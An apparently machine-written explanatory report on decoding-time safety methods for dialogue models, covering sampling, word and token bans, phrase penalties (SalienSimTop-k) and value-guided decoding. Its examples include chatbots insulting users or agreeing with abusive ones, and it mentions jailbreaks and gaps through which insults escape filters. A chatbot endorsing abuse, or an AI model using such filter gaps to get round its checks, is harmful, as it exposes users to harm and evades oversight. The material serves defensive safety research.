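# Decoding-time methods for reducing harmful replies from dialogue language models

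## How a dialogue model chooses its words, and where decoding can be changed

A dialogue language model is a program that replies to people in ordinary text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. A decoding intervention changes that procedure without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model without any intervention is called the base model. Engineers use decoding interventions to keep abusive, toxic or dangerous text out of replies. The methods range from a list of forbidden words to a second model that reads each finished reply and can reject it. Much of the early research used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and some of the methods now run in commercial products.

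### From scores to a word

Suppose a user has written "I got the answer wrong again" and the reply so far reads "You are". Suppose also that the vocabulary holds only four tokens, where a real one holds tens of thousands. The model gives each token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

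Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which has no effect when $T = 1$. The table shows the result for one set of logits under several common settings, with top-k and top-p both applied at $T = 1$.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learning | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| close | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
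| stupid | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.14 |
| purple | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probabilities of the possible next tokens as pieces with a total length of 1, and sampling as throwing a dart at them. Greedy decoding takes the largest piece instead of throwing a dart. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. A temperature below 1 gives the large pieces more of the total length, and a temperature above 1 makes the pieces more even. Top-k sampling removes all but the k largest pieces and stretches those to restore the total length to 1.

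Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because no single k fits every step, since sometimes hundreds of tokens are reasonable and sometimes only one is. In the example, "learning" and "close" have a combined probability of 0.83, so a p of 0.9 also keeps "stupid". The probability of "stupid" rises from 0.136 to 0.140 because removing "purple" redistributes its probability among the remaining tokens. Developers often combine temperature, top-k and top-p. For the Qwen3 models, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives recommended settings of 0.6 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 20 for top-k.

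None of these settings distinguishes harmful tokens from harmless ones. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the insult's probability from 0.14 to 0.04 here only because the insult was an unlikely token to begin with. If it had been the most likely token, the same setting would have raised its probability.

Beam search instead carries several partial replies forward at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Suppose "learning" has a probability of 0.61 and its best continuation 0.30, while "close" has a probability of 0.22 and its best continuation 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "learning" and produces a pair with probability 0.61 × 0.30 = 0.18, while a beam of two finds the pair with probability 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.21. The method suits translation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge it a poorer fit for dialogue in *Beyond Tokens*,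 a survey of decoding methods. Beam search also tends to get stuck in loops. When Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-2 with 32 beams, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

The most probable text is often atypical. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which almost never happens. Sampling is therefore preferred for open-ended conversation, but it can draw a bad token.

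### Why one token commits the rest

Once the software has drawn a token, that token becomes part of the input for every later step. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ is a product of such steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Ordinary decoding has no step that removes a token once it has been chosen. If the model samples "stupid" after "You are", it then predicts what usually follows "You are stupid" in human writing, which is seldom an apology. Holtzman and colleagues measured a simple case of text reinforcing itself in GPT-2. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition of a phrase made a further repetition more probable.

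Similarly, toxic text tends to lead to more toxic text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the first halves of sentences from the web and drew 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of the toxic openings, against 48% of the others. People wrote those openings, but a model conditions on its own earlier tokens in the same way, so the result probably also holds when the model itself begins an insult. This is only a tendency, since harmless openings can also lead to toxic text, and a model with safety training may break off partway and refuse.

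### What counts as a harmful reply

A reply can insult the user ("You are stupid"). It can endorse the user's abuse of other people, as when a user writes that everybody in the next town is a thief and the chatbot answers "I agree with you!" It can also help with a dangerous request, for example by explaining how to get through a neighbour's locked front door.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar classification for the chatbots of its time. Its example of a system that produces offensive content itself is Tay, which Microsoft launched and shut down in March 2016. It treats uncritical agreement with a hateful user as a separate failure. The remaining category is unsafe advice in an emergency, such as a voice assistant's muddled answer that led a person on a strong painkiller to believe that drinking was fine until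 10 p.m. With newer models, the worry is more often that they will give competent help to someone who means harm.

Most interventions rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores a text as safe or unsafe. A classifier can catch "You are stupid" from the reply alone, but it must also read the conversation to catch "I agree with you!", which is harmful only as an answer to something hateful. A guard model is a safety classifier that runs alongside the dialogue model and checks its replies. The guard model in *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reads the user's message and all the text generated so far, then returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

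Classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, and any intervention that depends on them is affected by these errors. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that toxicity detectors rely too much on particular words and overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

Early work mostly measured rude text. *RealToxicityPrompts* is typical and uses a toxicity score, an automatic estimate of rudeness from a tool trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Recent work mostly measures whether models help with dangerous requests. Results on one do not carry over to the other, chiefly because an insult often depends on one or two words, while instructions for breaking into a house can be polite throughout and contain no word that a filter would list. A method that halves the rate of swearing may therefore have no effect on such instructions. Tests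 of whether a model refuses dangerous requests also don't measure how it behaves when a user taunts it.

The base models also differ. GPT-2 continued text and had no training in refusal, while a current chat model refuses many dangerous requests before any intervention is applied. Even among chatbots, reducing insults did not reduce endorsement of harmful statements. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abusive users.

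### Why intervene after safety training

Developers train dialogue models to refuse harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning them on examples and on human preferences, but the trained models still give some harmful replies. When Hu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model, on a set of safety test questions with no intervention, a classifier flagged 12.28% of its replies as harmful.

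More training could narrow such a gap, but Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce a model's general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the base model or the objective changes. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) adds that training may fall behind new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A decoding intervention avoids retraining, so an operator can add a rule one day and remove it the next. The operator can also adjust the intervention's strength, often by changing a single number, and run the same model with a strict setting for a children's service and a looser one for novelists.

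Objections to decoding-time methods are mostly about side effects. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) criticizes these methods for adding computation to every reply and making replies less useful. It also finds that they transfer poorly from one model to another. This weakens the claim that they save work, because a method that needs fresh tuning for each new model only shifts some of the work to that tuning.

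### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules out certain output, while a soft constraint makes it less likely. In the example, a hard constraint on "stupid" sets its probability to 0 and rescales the other three probabilities. A soft constraint might subtract 2 from its logit, which lowers the probability from 14% to 2%. If fifty replies reached the same point, the chance of at least one "stupid" would still be about 65%.

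OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a `logit_bias` option that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token. Values between −1 and 1 make the token slightly more or less likely, and −100 should ban it.

Hard constraints can do more than ban individual words. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes decoders that check, before each token, whether any valid ending would remain. In its toy task, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2" the decoder forbids "+", because that would make the even number 2 a term in the sum, but it allows another "2", because "1+221" is still possible. Every output that such a decoder returns satisfies the rule. This is a strong guarantee for computer code, since a grammar or a type system can state the rule exactly. No comparable grammar exists for insults,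 so a hard constraint for safety guarantees only that a reply passes a proxy test for harm, such as a word list or a classifier's threshold, which can be wrong.

Either kind of constraint changes the model's usual behaviour, and researchers commonly measure the change with KL divergence. They take the ratio of each token's probability under the changed distribution to its probability under the base model, then average the logarithms of these ratios over tokens drawn from the changed distribution. The result is 0 when nothing has changed. In the example it is 0.15 for the ban and 0.08 for the penalty of 2. By this measure, deleting tokens and rescaling the rest in proportion is the smallest change that rules those tokens out. Einbinder and colleagues prove this for their own filter, which forbids a token when it estimates too low a chance that the finished reply will be safe.

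A change may not be worth making even if the divergence is small, because the reply might have been safe without it. Einbinder and colleagues object that most existing methods do not limit how often such needless interventions happen.

### Where to intervene, and with what access

Software can act on single tokens, on a partial reply or on a complete one. Acting on tokens can stop "stupid" before it appears, but most of the reply does not exist yet, and it may be hard to tell from one token where the text is heading. A check on a partial reply has a sentence or so to judge. If the text has gone wrong, the software can stop, or it can backtrack, which means deleting the last stretch and trying again. A check on the complete reply covers all of the text, but it can make the user wait, and the whole text is wasted if it fails.

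| What the software changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, directly | Logits, or a provider's setting that alters them |
| The computation behind the probabilities | Hidden states |
| A partial reply | The text so far, and a way to stop and resume from a chosen point |
| A complete reply | Finished text only |

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its logits. PPLM, an early method, used a toxicity classifier to guide changes to these states in GPT-2. SafeInfer, described in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), adds a "safety amplification vector" to the hidden state and then also adjusts the token probabilities. Wang and colleagues class changes to hidden states separately from decoding, while *Light Alignment* counts them among decoding-time methods.

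Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has all of this access. Customers of a closed model have much less, and some recent models have dropped part of it. OpenAI offers log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position but warns that support differs for newer reasoning models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message refusing them for such models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Both models also reject any request that supplies the start of the reply, so a customer cannot cut a reply back to a safe point and have the model continue from there.

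The providers themselves can still intervene at every level. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to stop a reply mid-stream since the Claude 4 models, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial reply. OpenAI lets customers have a moderation model score or block the output. Customers of the most restricted models can check the text against their own rules as it arrives, but if it fails, they have to request a new reply from the beginning.

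## Blocking words and penalising phrases

The simplest decoding intervention is to block every word on a list. This takes almost no computation, and anyone can read and change the list. It reliably removes the listed words, but many harmful replies contain none of them. In 2020, this limitation led one group of researchers to penalise phrases instead.

### Turning a word list into a token ban

Blocklists contain words, but a model produces tokens, so the software has to convert each listed word into tokens. Gehman and colleagues, who tried a list of profanity and slurs on GPT-2, banned only the token that would complete a listed word. Suppose "stupid" is on the list and the model splits it into "stup" and "id". The model could still write "stup", but their rule would then set the logit of "id" to minus infinity, so the word would have to end differently, perhaps as "stupor" or a misspelt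 insult. The model could still use "id" elsewhere, as in "candid".

Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, used a blunter rule that banned every piece of every listed word at all times, which turned a list of 254 words into 404 forbidden tokens. With the split above, the model could no longer use "stup" or "id", so it would lose its usual way of writing "stupendous" and "candid". Lu and Lam acknowledge that toxic and harmless words can share pieces. They also propose deleting the pieces from the model's files, so that someone who obtains the files cannot lift the ban.

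A list can also miss variants of the words it contains, since one that includes "idiot" may not include "idiotic". *Don't Say It!* (2026) addresses this problem in models that play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. It bans any token that is a prefix of a forbidden stem or starts with one. Taken literally, a ban on "stupid" would then also remove the token "st", which a model might use to begin "student". *Don't Say It!* notes that such a ban sometimes suppresses appropriate words, and also tests an alternative that deletes a word only once it is complete. *Antislop* (2025), which targets clichés rather than harm, acts only on whole phrases, also to avoid suppressing appropriate words.

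### What a ban does to a model that swears

Word bans seem to work best on a model whose main fault is its vocabulary. Lu and Lam tested their ban on NSFW-3B, an open model that its makers trained to use dirty words, and asked GPT-4 to rate the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 1. The rating fell from 0.89 to 0.66 when they banned a quarter of the tokens on their list, and to 0.13 when they banned all of them. They also tried discarding toxic replies and generating new ones, but this failed on more than 80% of the test cases even after three retries, because nearly everything the model wrote contained a swearword. Changing the token probabilities has an advantage over generating new replies when almost every candidate is bad.

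The replies that replaced the swearing varied in quality. When a user said they liked horses, the original model replied that horses were beautiful and strong, with a swearword in the middle. The model with the ban replied that it used to find it weird to see people talking to a machine. In another example, the reply listed under the ban calls the user a moron and includes a censored swearword, although the paper marks it as clean. The reply listed for the original model is polite, so the two may be swapped in the paper.

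Lu and Lam also ran the ban on a Llama 3.1 base model, whose replies GPT-4 had already rated 0.00 for toxicity. By that rating, none of the replies needed changing. On one version of the test set, the replies' overlap with human reference replies (the BLEU score) fell from 53.7 to 49.7. On a reworded version it barely changed. Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, rose from 0.719 to 0.804, which Lu and Lam count as an improvement. They suggest that removing common word pieces spreads probability over more of the vocabulary. That would raise distinct-2 even if the replies read no better, and the reply about horses suggests that some of the added variety is irrelevant text.

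### A fixed adjustment for every token

A ban treats each token as either forbidden or free. Gehman and colleagues also tried vocabulary shifting, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own bonus or penalty:

$$z_i' = z_i + \beta\,(w_i \cdot t)$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's ordinary logit, and $w_i$ is a pair of learned numbers, one for the token's association with toxic text and one for non-toxic text. The vector $t$ selects the non-toxic number, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers froze GPT-2's weights and trained only the pairs, so that the adjusted logits better predicted about 150,000 documents labelled toxic and as many labelled non-toxic.

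In the earlier example, "stupid" had a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 14% after "You are". Suppose its learned number is −0.5 and the other three tokens have 0. With the $\beta$ of 3 that Gehman and colleagues used, the logit falls to −1.0 and the probability to 3%. The model can still choose the word if the context raises its logit enough. However, the adjustment does not depend on the context, so the logit also falls by 1.5 when the model is about to write "There are no stupid questions".

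The learned terms also do not always reflect what the tokens themselves mean. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learns one fixed term per token too, but does so to make answers more accurate. It suppressed fragments such as "reet" because they occur in words like "street". The paper describes its token scores as "empirical correlations, not semantic rules". A toxicity term learned from documents could likewise penalise a harmless fragment because it often appears inside insults.

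The table shows how both methods did on GPT-2. Each figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | No opening | Toxic opening | Non-toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 27% | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shifting, β = 3 | 31% | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |

These figures understate small improvements, because one toxic continuation out of 25 is enough to count. If all toxic openings were equally risky, a drop from 88% to 81% would mean that the share of individual continuations that were toxic fell from about 8% to about 6%. Even so, further training did far better than either method. For 327 of the openings, every model in the study, including those with an intervention, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Some of those openings were harmless but ended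 with an open quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of".

Vocabulary shifting made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 18.04 to 19.00 at $\beta = 3$ and to 18.13 at $\beta = 1$.

### Removing the words from BlenderBot

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested word lists on BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. BlenderBot used beam search with ten partial replies, and they blocked any of these from continuing with a listed word or phrase. They hoped the search would find another way to say the same thing, so that even an overcautious list would do little damage to the conversation.

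The researchers generated replies to 2,000 Reddit conversations and measured the share that contained a word from a standard list of offensive terms and the share that a trained safety classifier flagged.

| BlenderBot with | Replies with a listed word | Replies flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Word list from ParlAI, Facebook's dialogue software | 0% | 9.1% |
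| Word list from Carnegie Mellon University | 0% | 7.9% |
| List of gendered words | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Blocking with either offensive-word list removed every listed word, but most of the flagged replies remained. Of the 2,000 replies generated without blocking, about 34 contained a word on the standard list and about 200 were flagged. Even if the classifier flagged all 34, at least 166 flagged replies contained no word on that list. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model can still produce unsafe replies using only safe words, and they did not pursue the method further.

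Their tests with hostile users include examples of such replies. When a user said they made fun of old people for being gross, BlenderBot replied, "Old people are gross, I agree." When another user described going to the park to take people's belongings, it replied that this sounded like a lot of fun. A list that blocked "gross" or "fun" would interfere with many harmless replies and still miss harmful ones that use other words.

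Blocking a list of gendered words left the rate of offensive words unchanged but lowered the flagged share to 9.4%, nearly as far as the ParlAI list did. Some of the ParlAI list's small benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the search rather than from removing offensive words. Or blocking gendered words may have helped because sexist remarks often contain them.

Blocking words also had little effect on how closely BlenderBot's replies matched human ones. On ConvAI2, a set of friendlier conversations between crowdworkers, the overlap fell from 0.182 to 0.181 with either offensive-word list. The classifier flagged only 1.8% of BlenderBot's replies there without blocking, and about the same share with it.

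Counting bad words is also a poor way to compare models. DialoGPT, a dialogue model that Microsoft built from GPT-2 with conversations from Reddit, used a listed word in 0.1% of its replies to the Reddit conversations, but the classifier flagged 21.4% of those replies. GPT-2 used a listed word in 5.7% of its replies, and the classifier flagged 8.0%. Microsoft had left offensive parts of Reddit out of DialoGPT's training data, which may explain why it rarely used listed words. The classifier also makes mistakes, but counting only listed words would have made DialoGPT look much safer than GPT-2.

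### Scoring phrases

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Nice Try, Kiddo*, tried to reduce ad hominem replies, which attack the person who wrote a post instead of answering the post. Word lists are particularly unsuited to this kind of harm. In the example that gave the paper its title, someone writes "You're the reason we need the #MeToo movement" and receives the reply "Nice try, kiddo." Other attacks call the writer a troll or correct their spelling. The researchers counted only attacks on the writer of the post, not on third parties.

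They reasoned that phrases are better evidence of an attack than single words are. Since no phrase always signals an attack, they also preferred a penalty to a ban. To find useful phrases, they asked crowdworkers to label replies to Twitter posts as attacks or non-attacks, then scored every sequence of three, four or five words by its salience:

$$S(u, a) = \frac{\text{count}(u, D_a) + \lambda}{\text{count}(u, D_{\text{other}}) + \lambda}$$

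The top of the fraction counts how often phrase $u$ occurs in replies with label $a$, and the bottom counts how often it occurs in the other replies. The researchers set the constant $\lambda$, which prevents division by zero, to 0.5. A phrase that occurs five times in attacks and never elsewhere scores 5.5 / 0.5 = 11. The researchers kept phrases that scored at least 5.5.

A phrase that never occurs outside attacks needs only three occurrences in attacks to make the list, because three give 3.5 / 0.5 = 7, while two give 5. One occurrence outside attacks raises the requirement to eight, and two raise it to fourteen. The list therefore depends heavily on which replies happened to be labelled, and one more harmless example can remove a phrase from it.

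Some of the highest-scoring phrases look like attacks, including "you're a troll" and "you're being a", which both scored 11. Others look harmless out of context. "Serious or not" had the highest score, 15, which a phrase can reach by appearing seven times in attacks and never elsewhere. "How can you" also scored 11, although many friendly questions begin with it. The researchers made a second list of phrases typical of replies without attacks, with "thank you for" at the top, and used both lists.

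### How SalienSimTop-k chooses a token

Sheng and colleagues named their method SalienSimTop-k because it adds a check for similarity to salient phrases to ordinary top-k sampling. It does not look for exact matches. It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its tokens, so that a new wording can still count as close to a known attack. At each position in the reply, the software does the following:

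1. It keeps the 40 most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws ten candidates.
2. If the position is one of the first five in the reply, or if the software has already backtracked five times, it accepts the first candidate without a check.
3. Otherwise it joins a candidate to the four tokens before it and averages the embeddings of these five tokens.
4. It measures the cosine similarity of this average to the average embedding of each attack phrase, and takes the mean. It then does the same for the non-attack phrases.
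5. It subtracts the non-attack similarity from the attack similarity. If the difference is 0 or less, it accepts the candidate. If not, it goes back to step 3 with the next candidate.
6. If all ten candidates fail, it deletes the previous token and draws again at that position.

The method combines a soft constraint on meaning, a way to reject candidates, and limited backtracking. The example below traces by hand a reply to the user message "I got the answer wrong again". The similarities are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

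| Position | Candidate | Five-token window | Attack similarity | Non-attack similarity | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Well , I think you | – | – | – | – | Accept unchecked |
| 6 | are | , I think you are | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.02 | Accept |
| 7 | being | I think you are being | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | Reject |
| 7 | nine others | I think you are … | – | – | above 0 | Reject all, delete "are" |
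| 6 | can | , I think you can | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.04 | Accept |
| 7 | do | I think you can do | 0.39 | 0.46 | −0.07 | Accept |

The reply now continues as "I think you can do" instead of something like "I think you are being careless". The published algorithm does not prevent the software from drawing "are" again after deleting it. If that happened, it would probably fail at position 7 again and use another of its five backtracks. After the fifth backtrack, it accepts every remaining token unchecked, even if the reply is turning into an attack again.

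Averaging the embeddings also discards word order, so "you are a troll" and "are you a troll" have the same average. The software compares each window with the whole list of attack phrases and takes the mean, so a perfect match with one phrase may count for little if the window is unlike the rest. One of the failures that Sheng and colleagues print contains "I'm sure you're a troll" well after the start of the reply, even though "you're a troll" was among the highest-scoring phrases on their list. Either averaging diluted the match or the software had run out of backtracks.

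### Short insults and the first five tokens

The exemption for the first five positions leaves a gap where many insults occur. Presumably these positions are exempt because the reply does not yet fill a five-token window. The first check comes at position six and covers tokens two to six. By then "You're a troll" is already complete, and a reply that ends there is never checked.

As the algorithm is written, backtracking can never change the first four tokens of a reply. If all ten candidates fail at position 6, the software deletes the fifth token. Position 5 is exempt, so the software accepts the first new candidate there and returns to position 6. "You are stupid", the example from the previous section, would therefore always get through.

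Sheng and colleagues do not break down the remaining attacks by length or position, so it is unclear how many got through this way. Since the phrase lists include three-word phrases, checking shorter windows near the start would be one way to catch more of these attacks. It would probably also reject more harmless openings, because two or three tokens give little evidence of how a reply will continue.

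### The experiment on DialoGPT

The researchers collected 14,585 English posts from Twitter, written between August and October 2020, on Black Lives Matter, #MeToo, veganism and working from home. They generated replies with the medium-sized DialoGPT, which has 355 million parameters, and compared SalienSimTop-k with three other methods:

- They fine-tuned DialoGPT on human replies to posts about working from home, which contained few attacks. This is retraining rather than a decoding intervention.
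- They searched for a trigger phrase to put in front of every post. The search produced "Franç casterbecca Unsure filler willpower", which means nothing but made attacks less likely.
- They ran PPLM, which changes the model's hidden states, with a classifier trained on their own labelled replies.

A separate classifier built on the language model BERT labelled each method's replies to all 14,585 posts. Crowdworkers then labelled 400 replies per method, 100 for each topic, and rated 100 replies per method from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the post. The table combines the results published in *Nice Try, Kiddo* and shows the human labels as totals over the four topics.

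| Method | Black Lives Matter | #MeToo | Veganism | Working from home | Attacks in 400 replies, by human label | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 31 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Trigger phrase | 12.6% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 22 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 11.1% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.0% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 24 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
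| SalienSimTop-k | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning and SalienSimTop-k | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 12 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The published table gives SalienSimTop-k an average relevance of 4.1, but the four topic scores in the same row are 3.2, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.1, which average 3.3, so this report uses 3.3. With the corrected figure, SalienSimTop-k's replies are about as relevant as those of DialoGPT with no intervention and slightly less relevant than those of the fine-tuned model.

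SalienSimTop-k clearly reduced attacks. The classifier's figures fell by more than two thirds on every topic, and the number of attacks in the human labels fell from 31 to 9. Sheng and colleagues also call it more effective than any other single method. The classifier's results support this on three topics, but fine-tuning did marginally better on working from home. The human labels do not support it, because they show 8 attacks with PPLM and 9 with SalienSimTop-k, and a difference of one in 400 is too small to tell which method is better.

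Classifier and human labels also give different results for combining methods. The classifier counted less than half as many remaining attacks when fine-tuning was added to SalienSimTop-k. Human labellers found 12 attacks with fine-tuning and 9 without it. That difference could again be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

The classifier's larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the classifier's own errors, so it does not settle these questions. In a test on 320 replies, half of them attacks, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 80%. Real replies contain far fewer attacks, so false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags. It flagged an average of 14.8% of DialoGPT's unmodified replies across the four topics, while human labellers counted fewer than 8% of their sample as attacks. The phrase lists and the classifier also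 came from the same pool of labelled replies, so avoiding those phrases may lower the classifier's count more than it lowers the number of actual attacks.

SalienSimTop-k has a clearer advantage over PPLM in reply quality. Coherence stayed at about the level of the unmodified model, while PPLM lowered it from 4.3 to 3.8. PPLM was also slower because it makes several passes for each token, whereas SalienSimTop-k produced a reply in under a second. On DialoGPT, 13% of SalienSimTop-k's operations tried another candidate or deleted a token instead of moving the reply forward. The share was 10% on the fine-tuned model, which had fewer attacks to avoid. Both figures suggest that the software usually accepted the first candidate. In the trace above, by contrast, 10 of 18 operations were retries or deletions.

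### Phrase lists against classifiers

Sheng and colleagues suggest that for harms that are subjective or hard to detect, phrase lists may be more useful than methods that rely on noisy classifiers. The classifiers' error rates give this some support. The classifier that steered PPLM was right about 76% of the time on validation data. When they built an attack classifier on DialoGPT itself, its F1 score was 72.6%, against 80.0% for the one built on BERT. A method guided by such a classifier at every token will often push the reply in the wrong direction.

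But the experiment tests the idea only loosely. If a noisy signal were the main problem, PPLM should have left more attacks in place, and by human label it did not. Its replies were less coherent, but that may come from changing hidden states rather than from the classifier's errors. The researchers also report PPLM at only one strength, the mildest of the five step sizes they tried, and SalienSimTop-k at only one threshold. A fair comparison would vary both and compare the quality of replies at the same rate of attacks.

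The quality ratings are also limited evidence. Each score for a topic is based on 25 replies, each judged by three raters, and the raters agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46 for relevance and 0.38 for coherence. All the evidence comes from one small model and four topics on English-language Twitter. The researchers say this leaves much room to explore whether the results generalise.

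A phrase list still needs labelled data. Crowdworkers labelled 2,400 pairs of posts and replies in the first round alone, and their disagreements affect the list as they would a classifier. An advantage of the list is that an operator can read it and delete "how can you" if it causes trouble. To cover another harm, such as condescension towards a particular group, the operator would need new labels and a new list. The approach looks much less promising for dangerous instructions, which may not contain any telltale phrase.

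## Steering each token by the predicted safety of the finished reply

Some methods estimate how likely the whole reply is to be safe if the model chooses a given token, then shift probability towards tokens with higher estimates. Word bans and phrase penalties, by contrast, depend on the words next to a token. Estimating the safety of the whole reply lets these methods lower the probability of a polite word that usually begins a harmful reply, which no word list would contain. However, the estimate concerns text the model has not yet generated, and errors in it limit what the methods can do.

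### The value function

Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked front door, and the model is about to choose the first token of its reply. The value function, V, is the probability that the reply will be safe when finished, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P(\text{finished reply is safe} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

The definition assumes that the base model writes the rest of the reply without any intervention. One could therefore estimate V by having the base model finish the reply 100 times and counting the safe results. Suppose the model might choose only three tokens, with these values:

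| First token | Base probability | V after the token |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Why | 0.1 | 0.8 |

"Sure" usually leads to instructions, "Sorry" to a refusal and "Why" to a question about the user's reasons. The value before a token is always the average of the values after each possible token, weighted by the base probabilities, so here V starts at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.47. Researchers use this rule to train estimates of V and to limit how often an intervention disturbs safe replies.

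V depends on the base model as well as on the text. A model that usually follows "Sure" by asking whether the neighbour has agreed would have a higher V at that point. V also depends on what is used to classify replies as safe, which in experiments is usually a classifier or another language model.

### Deriving the ideal distribution from Bayes' rule

An ideal intervention would choose tokens as the base model does in those of its replies that turn out safe. Of 1,000 replies to the question about the door, 600 would begin with "Sure", and 120 of those would be safe. "Sorry" would begin 270 safe replies and "Why" would begin 80. Of these 470 safe replies, 26% begin with "Sure", 57% with "Sorry" and 17% with "Why". Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

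$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}, \text{safe}) = P(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \times \frac{V(x, y_{1:t})}{V(x, y_{1:t-1})}$$

The new probability of a token is its base probability times V after the token, divided by V before it.

If V were exact, applying this rule at every step would prevent every unsafe reply. V after one token is V before the next, so multiplying the steps together cancels the intermediate values and leaves V for the finished reply (1 if safe, 0 if unsafe) divided by V at the start. Each safe reply therefore becomes 1/0.47, or about 2.1, times as likely, and each unsafe reply gets a probability of 0. Generating complete replies and discarding the unsafe ones would give the same distribution but waste the discarded text. Of all distributions that contain only safe replies, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

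Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, made the formula practical by training a small classifier to estimate V. They multiplied the classifier's output by the base model's probabilities and rescaled the products to add up to 1. To save time, they scored only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. The method needs the model's logits but not its hidden states. Yang and Klein say that a user can swap in any other model with the same tokenizer, although strictly the new model would have a different V.

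Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topic control and the formality of translations, not on safety. In the poetry test, GPT-2 had to complete a couplet with the right metre and rhyme and end the sentence. It succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE, 21% of the time after fine-tuning, and never without either. Shakespeare's lines passed the same automatic check 45% of the time. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee the desired property, because the classifier only approximates V.

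### Why scoring the text so far is different

An ordinary safety classifier would not flag "Sure" or anything after it until the reply contained actual instructions. By then, the software would have to delete text to take the reply in a different direction. A classifier can also flag a reply too early. For example, it might flag "Breaking into a house", but the sentence may continue "is a crime, so call a locksmith".

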